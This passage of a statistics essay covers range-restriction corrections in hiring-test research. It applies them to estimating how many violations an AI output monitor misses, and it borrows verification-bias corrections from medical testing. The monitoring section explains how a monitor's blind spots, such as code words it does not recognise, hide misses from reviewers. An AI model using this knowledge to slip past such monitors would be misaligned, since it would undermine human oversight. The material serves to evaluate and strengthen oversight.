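Sackett and his co-authors argue that many of these figures are too high because meta-analysts applied correction factors from one kind of study to another. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and measure their performance later. In a concurrent study, they test people who already work for the employer. Calculating U directly requires the applicants' scores, which concurrent studies don't have, so meta-analysts calculated an average U from the predictive studies and used it to correct both kinds.

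This is a problem because range restriction is probably less severe in concurrent studies than in predictive ones. An employer may have used the test to decide whom to hire in a predictive study, but almost certainly didn't in a concurrent one. Selection in concurrent studies is therefore indirect, and U is probably close to 1. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, estimate that about 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent.

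The error can be large. Suppose a test's true validity is 0.46. A fifth of the studies are predictive, with a U of 1.67 and an observed correlation of 0.30, and the rest are concurrent, with a U of 1.05 and an observed correlation of 0.44. The average observed correlation is about 0.41. Correcting this average with a U of 1.67 gives 0.60, which is much further from 0.46 than the uncorrected average is.

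Three meta-analyses had little evidence for their correction factors. A European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests included 120 studies but had estimates of U for only 20, and researchers had inferred more than half of those from hiring rates rather than calculating them from scores. The average U was 1.61, although 78% of the studies used current employees. A meta-analysis of interviews had U for 14 of 245 studies. A third was corrected on the assumption that employers in its concurrent studies had hired only 5% of applicants, even though the U in its predictive studies implies hiring about half.

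The best-known figure is Schmidt and Hunter's validity of 0.51 for cognitive ability. It came from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a US government test, and Hunter had reached it in steps:

1. The average observed correlation with supervisors' ratings was 0.28.
2. Supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise lowers the correlation. Correcting for it raised the figure to 0.36.
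3. Correcting for range restriction with a U of 1.5 raised it to 0.51.

Sackett and colleagues reject the third step. Employers had not used GATB scores to hire anyone in these studies, so all the selection was indirect. By the formula above, a U of 1.5 would mean that employers hired on something that correlated very highly with the GATB, at about 0.9 if they hired the top 40% of applicants or about 0.8 if they hired only the top 5%. Hunter had no applicant data, so he estimated the spread of applicants' scores by pooling employees from many different jobs. But applicants for any one job are probably more alike than workers in general.

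The revised figures below are lower for all six methods.

| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter (1998) | Sackett and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Structured interviews, which ask every applicant the same planned questions, now have the highest validity of any method reviewed. Cognitive ability had been central to Schmidt and Hunter's account of hiring, so the drop in its validity to 0.31 attracted the most attention.

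Not all of these changes come from range restriction. For cognitive ability, dropping Hunter's third step takes the figure from 0.51 to 0.36. The rest of the fall comes from including jobs of all complexity levels and adding other sets of studies. The figure for structured interviews would have fallen to 0.37 without the correction, but a newer meta-analysis with higher results raised the average to 0.42.

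### The principle of conservative estimation

Sackett and colleagues dropped most of the old corrections for range restriction without replacing them, following what they call the "principle of conservative estimation".

They describe three options for a researcher who discovers that a correction is too large. The best is to collect the information needed for a proper correction, but this could take years. In the meantime, the researcher can keep using the current correction or leave the result uncorrected, perhaps noting that it may be somewhat low. They recommend leaving it uncorrected when there is no sound basis for estimating how severe the restriction was.

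This reasoning depends on the likely sizes of the two errors. If U in concurrent studies is at most about 1.10, leaving out the correction turns a true validity of 0.39 into 0.36, whereas correcting that 0.36 with a U of 1.5 would give 0.50. If restriction were known to be severe, the same principle would support making the correction, because the uncorrected figure would then be further from the true validity.

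They also make corrections where they trust the data. They kept the correction in one meta-analysis of integrity tests because it had focused on applicants and taken its U from predictive studies. They raised its estimate from 0.41 to 0.44 because it had used the formula for direct selection when selection was probably indirect.

### Objections and replies

Sackett and colleagues and the critics both accept Case 2 and the other standard formulas. They disagree mainly about how severe range restriction is in concurrent studies.

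Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation Against Correcting*, argue that range restriction could be severe. They think it plausible that the criteria employers used to hire correlate as highly as 0.90 with the test, and they cite studies in which hiring 30% of applicants or fewer was not extreme. A correlation of 0.90 and a hiring rate of 30% would give a U of about 1.57 under the formula for indirect selection. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, reply that such settings exist but are too uncommon to make up most of the studies.

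*It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) gives a reason why the correlation might be high for cognitive ability in particular. Employers who use no ability test still look for people who can reason and learn, judging this from education and interviews. People also tend to move into jobs that match their ability. Employees in any one job might therefore be much more alike in ability than the applicants.

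This sounds right for surgeons or engineers, but most jobs in the GATB studies were entry-level, and only 4% of the studies involved jobs requiring a degree, according to *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023). Cucina and Hayes, who also criticize the revised figures, doubt that people sort themselves into jobs by ability, because people are bad at estimating their own ability. They conclude that nobody has a solid explanation for restriction as severe as Hunter's.

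It may not have been that severe. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”*, repeated Hunter's method on a newer set of GATB studies of about the same size. After an adjustment for the difference between applicants for one job and workers in general, they got a U of only 1.06. They also cite a 2019 reanalysis of the older studies, which gives about 1.16 after the same adjustment. Starting from 0.36 and using Case 2 as an approximation, these values lead to quite different validities:

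| Source of U | U | Corrected validity |
|---|---:|---:|
| No correction | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Newer GATB studies | 1.06 | 0.38 |
| Reanalysis of the older studies | 1.16 | 0.41 |
| Hunter's estimate | 1.50 | 0.50 |

(Hunter's own figure was 0.51; the difference is due to rounding.) On this evidence, Hunter's correction was much too large, but leaving the older studies uncorrected probably gives an estimate that is a little too low.

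If range restriction is much worse in predictive studies than in concurrent ones, predictive studies should also show lower observed correlations. Oh and colleagues quote a 1984 meta-analysis by Neal Schmitt and others, which found roughly equal correlations in the two kinds of study. In their reply to the commentaries, Sackett and his co-authors point out that, in the rest of the quoted sentence, Schmitt and others reported lower correlations in predictive studies where the employer had used the test for hiring. For cognitive ability tests, the average correlation was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer had not used the test, and 0.26 where it had.

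This pattern supports Sackett and colleagues only moderately, because the studies also differed in their jobs and tests. Cucina and Hayes cite a 1980 meta-analysis in which predictive studies averaged 0.23 and concurrent ones 0.21. But that meta-analysis didn't separate the predictive studies by whether the employer had used the test, so it can't settle the question.

Oh and colleagues also object that few employers in predictive studies hire on a single test, so selection is mostly indirect there too. Sackett and colleagues agree but point out that a test that makes up half of the basis for hiring will correlate highly with the whole. If an employer adds two equally weighted tests that correlate 0.25, each correlates 0.79 with the total. Hiring the top half on that total gives a U of about 1.29, compared with 1.09 for hiring on a separate interview that correlates 0.50 with the test.

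A 2025 study by Fine compared new applicants with existing customers at two large financial institutions, using the same assessment and the same measure of performance. The applicants had not yet been selected, and the validities in the two groups did not differ significantly, which is consistent with little range restriction among the customers. But the applicants showed signs of trying to make a good impression, which could have lowered the validity in their group and hidden some restriction among the customers. Institutions may also select customers differently from employees.

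Oh and colleagues make a further objection that I'd be wary of dismissing on the grounds that U is small.

Sackett and colleagues used a method called Case IV to estimate how far range restriction could lower a validity, and the critics argue that it substantially understates the reduction. Case IV is accurate only if the basis for hiring relates to performance entirely through the trait that the test measures. An interview that also measures diligence or social skill breaks this condition. In the earlier interview example, hiring lowered the test's correlation from 0.30 to 0.20 even though U was only 1.09. If many employers hired this way, the uncorrected validities could be well below the true ones, and the principle of conservative estimation would lose much of its justification.

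The two sides also disagree about what counts as adequate information. Oh and colleagues would estimate the spread of applicants' scores by taking the spread in national data on job applicants and reducing it by about 10%, because applicants for one job are more alike than applicants for all jobs. They consider this better than assuming no range restriction. They add that the traditional formulas don't directly apply when employers reject applicants at several stages, which is increasingly common.

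More recently, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, criticized the ranking of selection methods for comparing some validities corrected for range restriction with others left uncorrected. Suppose two tests both have a true validity of 0.46 and an observed correlation of 0.30. If researchers have a trustworthy U for only one of them, they will report 0.46 for that test and 0.30 for the other, and an employer will choose between two equally good tests based on which had better records. Bobko and colleagues propose treating range restriction the same way for every method and reporting how the results change under different assumptions.

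Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025), in *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, respond that conservative estimation has a narrow meaning and that most of these criticisms concern their other choices. That may be true, but the problem with the ranking follows directly from correcting only where good data exist. If some validities are too low and others aren't, the ranking can be wrong, even though a single validity that is slightly too low does little harm.

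The dispute continued in September 2025, when several of the critics jointly published *In defence of cognitive ability testing*. Better formulas are unlikely to end it, because most of the concurrent studies did not record how the employer had chosen its staff or how much the original applicants' scores varied.

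## Applying range-restriction corrections to an AI monitor

A company that screens AI outputs can compare its pipeline to a hiring process, with the monitor as the test and the flagged outputs as the applicants who are hired.

| Hiring | Monitoring |
|---|---|
| All applicants | All logged outputs |
| Test score | Monitor's score |
| Hiring everyone above a certain score | Flagging every output above the threshold |
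| Job performance | Reviewer's verdict |
| Rejected applicants, whose work nobody sees | Unflagged outputs, which nobody reads |

In the simplest pipeline, whether reviewers read an output depends only on its score. This is direct selection, so Case 2 is the formula to try. No published study seems to have used it on an AI monitor or an AI judge (a language model that grades other models' answers), so the analysis here is original and not an established method.

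Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, describes the same problem without correcting for it. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against checklists, and calculated a standard reliability statistic from its verdicts. In simulations of a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality, which Zhu attributes to range restriction. Zhu recommends comparing the judge's verdicts with known right answers or varying its instructions, depending on the question.

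*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a different correction. It uses human-labelled outputs to estimate an AI judge's recall and the share of negatives the judge labels correctly, then adjusts the judge's results for both kinds of error. A company can't use this method to find its monitor's recall, because recall is an input to the adjustment.

### What a complete score log adds

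Case 2 requires U, the spread of scores among all applicants divided by the spread among those hired, and personnel researchers often have to guess it. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, note that organisations sometimes discard the scores of rejected applicants, and advise keeping them. If the monitor logs every score, the company can calculate U exactly from the scores of all outputs and those of the flagged outputs.

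Knowing U exactly helps less than one might expect, because its value depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the company sorts its 2,000 flagged transcripts into three bands:

| Flagged transcripts | Number | Violations | Violation rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest scores | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Middle scores | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| Lowest scores | 1,400 | 280 | 20% |
| Total | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |

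If the monitor rates transcripts from 0 to 10, these bands might have scores of 10, 9 and 8, while 98,000 unflagged transcripts score 1 and the other 900,000 score 0. The standard deviation is then 0.66 among the flagged transcripts but 0.48 among all transcripts, because nearly all of them score 0. U is 0.72, so there is no range restriction in the usual sense. The correlation between score and verdict is 0.39 among the flagged transcripts, and the Case 2 correction lowers it to 0.29.

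The company could instead convert the scores to a normal distribution by rank, so that the top 0.2% of transcripts get scores from the top 0.2% of that distribution. The standard deviation among the flagged transcripts is then about 0.27 of the standard deviation among all transcripts, so U is 3.7. If violations are evenly spread within each band, the correlation among the flagged transcripts is 0.36, which Case 2 raises to 0.82. The corrected correlation is almost three times as high as before, although the transcripts, their order and the verdicts are the same.

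Case 2 would be right if the scores were on a scale where the violation rate rises linearly, but the company can check this only above the threshold. Logging more scores can't make up for the missing verdicts on unflagged outputs. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* proves that labels from inside the selected set can't establish any useful upper limit on the number of misses, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

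### Testing the assumptions

Case 2 assumes that the average outcome rises in a straight line with the score and that outcomes vary by the same amount at every score. A reviewer's verdict is yes or no, so the average outcome is the violation rate. A straight line can give impossible violation rates below zero.

On the bell-curve scale, the best straight line through the flagged verdicts gives a violation rate of 30% at the average flagged score. The predicted rate falls by about 60 percentage points for each standard deviation the score drops. It reaches zero at roughly the 3,800th-highest transcript, not far below the threshold at the 2,000th. At the average score among all transcripts, the predicted rate is about −160%.

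The corrected correlation of 0.82 is also impossible. Normally distributed scores can't correlate more than about 0.80 with a yes-or-no verdict, even if the monitor ranks every violation above every innocent transcript. That maximum applies only when half of all transcripts are violations. When 0.1% are violations, the maximum is about 0.11.

The assumption of equal variation also fails, because verdicts vary most when half are yes and hardly at all when nearly all are no. Reviewers will often disagree with the monitor about transcripts in a band with a 40% violation rate, but in a band with a 0.04% rate, almost every verdict would be the same.

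Flagging reverses the usual effect of range restriction because it raises the share of violations from 0.1% to 30%, which leaves much more variation in the verdicts for the scores to predict. If the monitor misses 400 violations, mostly with scores not far below the threshold, the correlation among all transcripts is only about 0.09. The uncorrected correlation of 0.36 is already too high, and the Case 2 correction raises it further.

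#### Methods for yes-or-no outcomes

Psychologists have methods designed for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a student graduates. According to Pfaffel and colleagues, the earlier methods require the base rate, which researchers usually don't know. They propose filling in the missing outcomes instead:

1. Fit a curve that gives the probability of success at each score, using only the people selected.
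2. Use the curve to assign a random success or failure to each rejected applicant.
3. Calculate the correlation and the base rate from the completed data.
4. Repeat this 20 times and average the results.

This method would suit a monitor better than Case 2 because its curve never predicts a negative rate and it estimates the base rate directly. In simulations with 500 applicants, it usually estimated the correlation more precisely than Case 2 did. It also estimated the base rate with almost no bias when at least 30% of applicants were selected.

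But the simulations covered only base rates and selection rates between 10% and 90%. When the employer selected 10% of applicants, the method overestimated the base rate by about 7 percentage points on average. An error of that size would be about 70 times the monitor's true base rate of 0.1%. The simulated data also came from distributions that such methods handle well, so real data could produce larger errors. Pfaffel and colleagues urge caution when more than 70% of outcomes are missing, and a monitor that flags 0.2% of outputs leaves 99.8% of outcomes missing.

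#### Extrapolating from 0.2% of the outputs

An employer that hires the top half of applicants rejects one applicant for each one it hires, while the company has 499 unread transcripts for each one its reviewers read.

Tests on real data suggest that the correction becomes unreliable long before that. In *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, Gross and Fleischman used school records from 913 children with complete scores on every test. They hid the outcomes of children who would not have been selected, applied the correction and compared the result with the true correlation. When selection depended partly on a second test, as it usually did, the error was reliably below about 20% only if they hid no more than a fifth of the outcomes. When they hid 30%, some errors reached 37%.

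The correction did worst on a dataset where the outcome rose more and more steeply at high scores and varied less there. It overestimated the correlation so badly that using the uncorrected correlation was nearly always better. A monitor's violation rate probably rises with its score in a similar curve, since if violations are rare, the rate must be close to zero for most outputs and then rise sharply near the top scores.

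*Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) reviews simulations that show the same pattern. The correction tends to be too large when the regression line is steeper at extreme scores than in the middle, and too small when it is flatter at the extremes. Dunbar and Linn think flatter lines are more common with ability tests, which makes the correction fairly cautious in their field, but we can't assume the same for monitors.

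Strict selection also magnifies chance errors. Dunbar and Linn calculate that with 100 people and a U of 3, correcting a correlation roughly doubles its standard error, from 0.096 to 0.198. This is a smaller problem for a company with 2,000 verdicts, and collecting more verdicts can reduce the error further.

#### Violations the monitor doesn't recognise

Every version of the correction treats a low score as evidence that an output is harmless. This is reasonable for the kinds of violation the monitor can recognise, because a borderline case will tend to score higher than a harmless conversation. But the monitor may be unable to recognise other kinds. If it looks for chemical names, it might give a request that uses code words the same score as a cake recipe.

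*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* gives an example from company reports, in which relevant sentences may describe a concept in "heterogeneous, indirect, and context-dependent language". A keyword search will find the sentences that use the expected words, but labels on those sentences are little help in estimating how many others express the same idea differently.

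Suppose the monitor doesn't recognise 300 of the company's 400 missed violations, and these 300 are equally common at every score. The 2,000 flagged transcripts would contain about 0.6 violations of this kind on average, so reviewers would probably find one or none and wouldn't notice anything unusual about the curve. Below the threshold, the violation rate would fall as the recognisable violations ran out, then level off at about 0.03%. The flagged transcripts would contain too few of the unrecognised kind to make a fitted curve level off there.

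Employers face a milder version of this problem. Some applicants with low test scores would do excellent work because they have strengths the test doesn't measure. But an employer that hires half its applicants will also hire many people with those strengths, and can see how much the strengths matter.

### From a correlation to a miss rate

Even a perfect correction would give the company only a correlation, but the company wants to know what share of violations the monitor misses. Schonemann and Heene make a similar criticism of admissions tests. They argue that we can't judge a test's practical merit from its validity without also knowing the base rate (the share of applicants who are qualified) and the share of applicants admitted. In their example, a test has a validity of 0.15, 60% of applicants are qualified, and the university admits 30% of all applicants. The test then rejects two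 thirds of the qualified applicants.

Psychologists have had a way to make this conversion since 1939, when H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables showing the share of hires who would succeed at a given validity, base rate and hiring rate. The tables assume that test scores and job performance follow a joint normal distribution, which means each follows a bell curve, they have a straight-line relationship, and performance varies by the same amount at every test score. An employee counts as successful if their performance is above a cut-off.

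For a monitor, performance becomes severity, a hidden quantity that makes an output a violation when it passes a cut-off. The yes-or-no verdict is no longer a problem, because the straight line now relates the score to severity. The miss rate is

1 − P(score above threshold and severity above cut-off) / P(severity above cut-off)

The denominator is the base rate, which also sets the cut-off. The flag rate sets the threshold, and the correlation determines how often an output is above both.

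personnelSelectionUtility's *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, a guide to a software package, works through an employer that hires a fifth of its applicants when half would succeed. With a validity of 0.35, about 70% of the people hired succeed, up from 50% with random hiring. But the employer also rejects 72% of the applicants who would have succeeded.

The preview of the printed tables in O'Reilly's *Appendix A. The Taylor-Russell Tables* starts at a base rate of 5% and a hiring rate of 5%. The monitor's rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, but software can calculate the result for any values. With those two rates, the miss rate depends on the correlation between score and severity as follows:

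| Correlation with severity | Miss rate |
|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 91% |
| 0.70 | 76% |
| 0.90 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 21% |

No selection method in Sackett and colleagues' revised figures has a validity as high as 0.50, yet a monitor with that correlation would miss nine violations in ten. Small errors in the correlation also matter a lot near the top of the range, where raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 nearly halves the miss rate.

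The company doesn't know the base rate, however, and has to infer it together with the correlation. All the combinations below produce 2,000 flagged transcripts with 600 violations among them:

| Base rate | Correlation with severity | Miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.067% | 0.96 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 40% |
| 0.2% | 0.81 | 70% |
| 1% | 0.60 | 94% |

The three score bands can help choose between these combinations. With a correlation of 0.60, the violation rate would rise only from about 26% in the lowest flagged band to 46% in the highest, whereas reviewers found a rise from 20% to 80%. The combination that fits the bands best has a correlation of about 0.91 and a base rate of about 0.09%. It predicts violation rates of 19%, 45% and 76%, from the lowest band to the highest, and implies that the monitor missed about 300 violations, or roughly a third of the total.

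This answer depends on what the joint normal model assumes about the tails of the distribution. A base rate of 0.1% puts the cut-off for a violation more than three standard deviations above average severity. The bell curve and the straight line both have to be accurate that far out, but real data that look normal in the middle often have quite different extremes.

The model must also describe the unflagged transcripts correctly. Below the threshold, the violation rate it predicts falls faster and faster as the score drops. At a score that one transcript in ten exceeds, the fitted model predicts a rate of about one in a million, so it allows for almost no violations that the monitor doesn't recognise. It also assumes that violations differ only in severity, so that a weapon recipe and a deleted file lie on the same scale and the monitor detects both equally well.

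### Three curves that fit the same verdicts

The company can avoid correlations by plotting the violation rate at each score, which statisticians call a calibration curve, and extending the curve below the threshold. *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) uses such curves to estimate how common something is, and notes that an item just above a threshold may be less likely to be a true positive than one near the top of the scale. In the company's flagged bands, violation rates fall from 80% to 40% to 20% as the score drops.

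Now suppose the company sorts its unflagged transcripts, which nobody has read, into three more bands of 10,000, 100,000 and 888,000 transcripts, in descending order of score. The violation rate halves from each flagged band to the next, so the simplest guess may be that it keeps halving. But it could also fall more steeply or drop immediately to zero.

| Unflagged band | Rate keeps halving | Rate falls steeply | Rate drops to zero |
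|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Next 10,000 | 10% (1,000 violations) | 3% (300) | 0% (0) |
| Next 100,000 | 5% (5,000) | 0.1% (100) | 0% (0) |
| Last 888,000 | 2.5% (22,200) | 0% (0) | 0% (0) |
| Violations missed | 28,200 | 400 | 0 |
| Miss rate | 98% | 40% | 0% |

All three curves fit the reviewers' verdicts exactly, because they are identical in the flagged bands. The second is the running example.

Outside knowledge can rule out some of these curves. An upper limit of 0.2% on the base rate would exclude the halving curve, which implies 2.9%, but not the other two. A sudden drop to zero seems unlikely when a fifth of the transcripts just above the threshold are violations, unless the company happened to set its threshold at a natural break in the scores.

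The lowest band has the greatest effect on the total, even though its transcripts look the safest. Each increase of 0.1 percentage points in that band's violation rate adds 888 misses, more than all the violations the monitor caught. A change from zero to 0.1% would be too small to see on a graph of violation rates from 0% to 100%, but it would raise the estimate from the steeply falling curve to 1,288 misses, a miss rate of 68%.

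Even among standard statistical curves, the estimated number of misses depends on which one is used. The joint normal model implies a probit curve, which gave about 300 misses. Pfaffel and colleagues' method uses a logistic curve. Fitted to the same three bands on the same bell-curve scale, the logistic curve predicts rates of about 76%, 44% and 19%, nearly identical to those of the probit curve. But it falls more slowly at low scores, so it implies about 600 misses and a miss rate of roughly 50%. The flagged verdicts give almost no reason to prefer one curve to the other.

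*Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) also uses the distribution of unlabelled scores. It assumes that the score distributions for positives and negatives each have a particular shape, for example a bell curve for positives and a skewed curve for negatives. It then finds the mixture of the two that best matches all the scores and the few available labels. This can work with only a handful of labels if the assumed shapes are right.

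The method seems much less promising for rare violations. In the running example, the 400 misses make up 0.04% of the unflagged transcripts, so they would barely change the overall distribution of scores. If the assumed shape for innocent transcripts were wrong by even a tenth of a percentage point in some range of scores, the method could count about 1,000 innocent transcripts as violations.

### Where the correction can help

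Range-restriction corrections are more useful for comparing scores within a pipeline. Suppose a first monitor filters the outputs, a second model scores those that pass, and reviewers rate their severity from 0 to 10. The company wants to know whether the first or the second score tracks severity better. Comparing the two scores' correlations with the reviewers' ratings among only these outputs can make the first score look worse than it is, because the filter narrows its range.

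That comparison is unfair to the first monitor. Its own scores decided which outputs passed, so their range is the most restricted. Dunbar and Linn calculate the size of this effect for two tests that correlate 0.50 with each other, when the employer selects people on the first:

| Share selected on the first test | First test's correlation with performance | Second test's correlation with performance |
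|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 5% | 0.21 | 0.30 |

The first test is better, but it looks worse once the employer selects half of the applicants or fewer. A company that misjudged its monitors in the same way might replace a good first monitor with a weaker one.

Applying the Case 2 formula to the first score and the indirect-selection formula to the second can reverse this. With 30% selected, these corrections bring Dunbar and Linn's correlations back to about 0.51 and 0.45. A pipeline that logs the first score for every output has the information both formulas require. The result is most trustworthy when reviewers give graded ratings, the filter passes a large share of outputs, and a plot of ratings against scores looks straight. A filter that passes only 0.2% of outputs fails the second condition, as it did for the miss rate.

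If the company only wants to choose between two second-stage models for the outputs that its current filter passes, it can compare them directly on those outputs without a correction. A correction is relevant if the company plans to loosen the filter or if it tested the two models behind different filters.

Comparisons between differently filtered groups can mislead in other fields too. *Beyond Correlation* (2024) divided audio recordings into groups by how highly people had rated them, and found that automated quality scores often agreed much less with people's ratings within a group than across all the recordings. *Validation of Pretrial Risk Assessments Used in Practice* simulated the effect of range restriction on risk scores, using data on 1,030 defendants awaiting trial. When the true correlation was 0.40, range restriction lowered the correlation for total scores by 1% to 29%.

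In the same simulations, another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), fell by only 1% to 13%. For a monitor, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent output. A company that has to compare filtered groups without a correction may therefore be better off using the AUC, though filtering can lower it too. Both measures fell further when officials' own judgement also influenced who was selected. Something similar could happen if staff add outputs to the review queue by hand.

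The company can also use the Taylor-Russell model for sensitivity analysis, to see how its conclusions would change under different assumptions. personnelSelectionUtility can run the calculation backwards to find the validity an employer would need to reach a target. The company could likewise calculate how strongly its monitor's scores would have to correlate with severity for a claimed miss rate to be true. Given 600 violations among 2,000 flagged transcripts, a miss rate of 10% would require a correlation of about 0.96. If tests on fully labelled data suggested a correlation closer to 0.80, the claim would be hard to believe, although the model's assumptions could also be wrong.

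The same guide advises users to treat normality as an assumption and to try alternatives when the data are skewed. For the running example, the company could report that the joint normal model gives about 300 misses, the logistic curve about 600 and continued halving 28,200. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting any single figure, but the true number could still fall outside it, because all three estimates could be wrong in the same direction if the monitor fails to recognise some kind of violation.

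Leaving the miss rate uncorrected makes the monitor look perfect, so it is not a cautious choice. It can be one for hiring tests, under Sackett and colleagues' principle of conservative estimation, because an uncorrected validity probably makes a test look a little worse than it is.

The company would learn more from a few verdicts on transcripts below the threshold than from another formula. Reviewers who read 200 random transcripts from the highest unflagged band could expect to find about 20 violations if the rate keeps halving, six if it falls steeply and none if it drops to zero.

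## Correcting with a few checked negatives: lessons from medical tests and selective labels

Medical researchers who evaluate a test often have definitive results for a few patients who tested negative. A standard correction uses these patients to estimate how many cases the test missed.

Estimates of a medical test's accuracy need correcting because doctors order the definitive check mainly for patients who test positive. Broemeling (2011) explains in *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* that women usually go on to pathology after a positive mammogram but not after a negative one. This causes the verification bias mentioned earlier. A researcher who calculates mammography's accuracy only from women with pathology results will overestimate its sensitivity, because the data include few of the cancers it missed. The researcher will also underestimate its specificity, the share of healthy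 patients who test negative.

Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, distinguish partial verification bias, where some patients get no definitive check, from differential verification bias, where some get a different check from the rest. If the patients with positive results get the better check, both sensitivity and specificity come out too high. A company could make this mistake by having experts investigate flagged transcripts with full access to the logs, while someone else skims a few unflagged ones.

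### The Begg–Greenes correction

Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the usual correction for partial verification bias in 1983. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates it with an invented cancer screening programme that scans 500 people. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 agree to a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy anyway, and 5 of those have cancer.

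Using only the people who had biopsies, sensitivity is 50 / 55, or 91%. The correction takes three steps:

1. Calculate the share of biopsied people with cancer, separately for abnormal scans (50 / 75, or 67%) and normal scans (5 / 40, or 12.5%).
2. Apply each share to everyone with that scan result. This gives about 67 cancers among the 100 people with abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 with normal scans.
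3. Recalculate the test's accuracy from these totals.

| Scan | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%, and specificity rises from 58% to 91%. The scan misses more than two cancers in five and rarely raises a false alarm. Without the correction, doctors would have believed that it finds nearly every cancer but often raises false alarms.

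In a monitoring pipeline where reviewers read every flagged transcript, only the unflagged row needs scaling up. If reviewers also read n of the 998,000 unflagged transcripts and find k violations among them, the correction becomes

recall = 600 / (600 + k × 998,000 / n)

### Why one missed case can change the estimate

In the cancer example, each biopsied person with a normal scan represents ten people with normal scans. One cancer more or fewer among the 40 biopsies therefore changes the estimated total by ten. Cronin and Vickers recalculated the corrected sensitivity for smaller numbers of cancers:

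| Cancers among 40 people with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

If the biopsies had found one cancer instead of two, the estimate would have risen from 77% to 87%. Chance alone could easily cause bigger changes. The 95% confidence interval for 5 cancers in 40 biopsies runs from 4% to 27%, which corresponds to a sensitivity between about 38% and 80%. If doctors had biopsied nobody with a normal scan, the correction would have been impossible because the formula would have required dividing zero by zero.

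The problem is worse for a monitor because violations in unflagged transcripts are much rarer than cancers in this example. Suppose reviewers read 2,000 random unflagged transcripts, as many as the monitor flags. Each one represents 499 unflagged transcripts, and the sample contains 0.8 violations on average.

| Violations found in 2,000 unflagged transcripts | Chance | Corrected recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
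| 0 | 45% | 100% |
| 1 | 36% | 55% |
| 2 | 14% | 38% |
| 3 or more | 5% | 29% or less |

The true recall is 60%, which is not a possible result. The most likely result is 100%.

Cronin and Vickers also simulated a screening study of 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy person. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For comparison, Broemeling estimates an AUC of 0.78 from 60 mammograms and calls this fair to good accuracy.

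The true AUC in the simulated data was 0.750. Cronin and Vickers hid the disease status of about 90% of the people, so that high scorers were much more likely than low scorers to have a known status, and then applied the correction. In five runs on the same 5,000 people, the corrected AUCs ranged from 0.550 to 0.852. A researcher could have called the same test nearly worthless or very good, depending on which low scorers got the definitive check.

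They then repeated the simulation 2,000 times. The corrected AUC averaged 0.758, so the correction was right on average. But the middle 95% of estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, about as wide a range as you would expect from a study of only 100 people with complete data. "Coverage" in the table below is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true AUC, and it should be 95%.

| People checked | Share checked | Middle 95% of estimates | Coverage |
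|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone | 100% | 0.728–0.774 | 95% |
| Mostly high scorers | 60% | 0.713–0.786 | 93% |
| Mostly high scorers | 30% | 0.677–0.813 | 89% |
| Mostly high scorers | 10% | 0.577–0.860 | 77% |
| A more even spread of scores | 10% | 0.677–0.820 | 93% |
| Almost no low scorers | 60% | 0.552–0.819 | 67% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to a monitor. Checking 500 people across the range of scores gave better estimates than checking 3,000 people, almost none of whom had low scores. A company that doubles its reviews by reading more transcripts just below the threshold could likewise learn little about those with lower scores.

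The confidence intervals were too narrow partly because of how Cronin and Vickers calculated them. They used bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the data to see how much the estimate varies. If the data contain no missed cases, none of these samples will either, so the estimated sensitivity is 100% every time and the confidence interval shows no uncertainty.

#### Published studies with few missed cases

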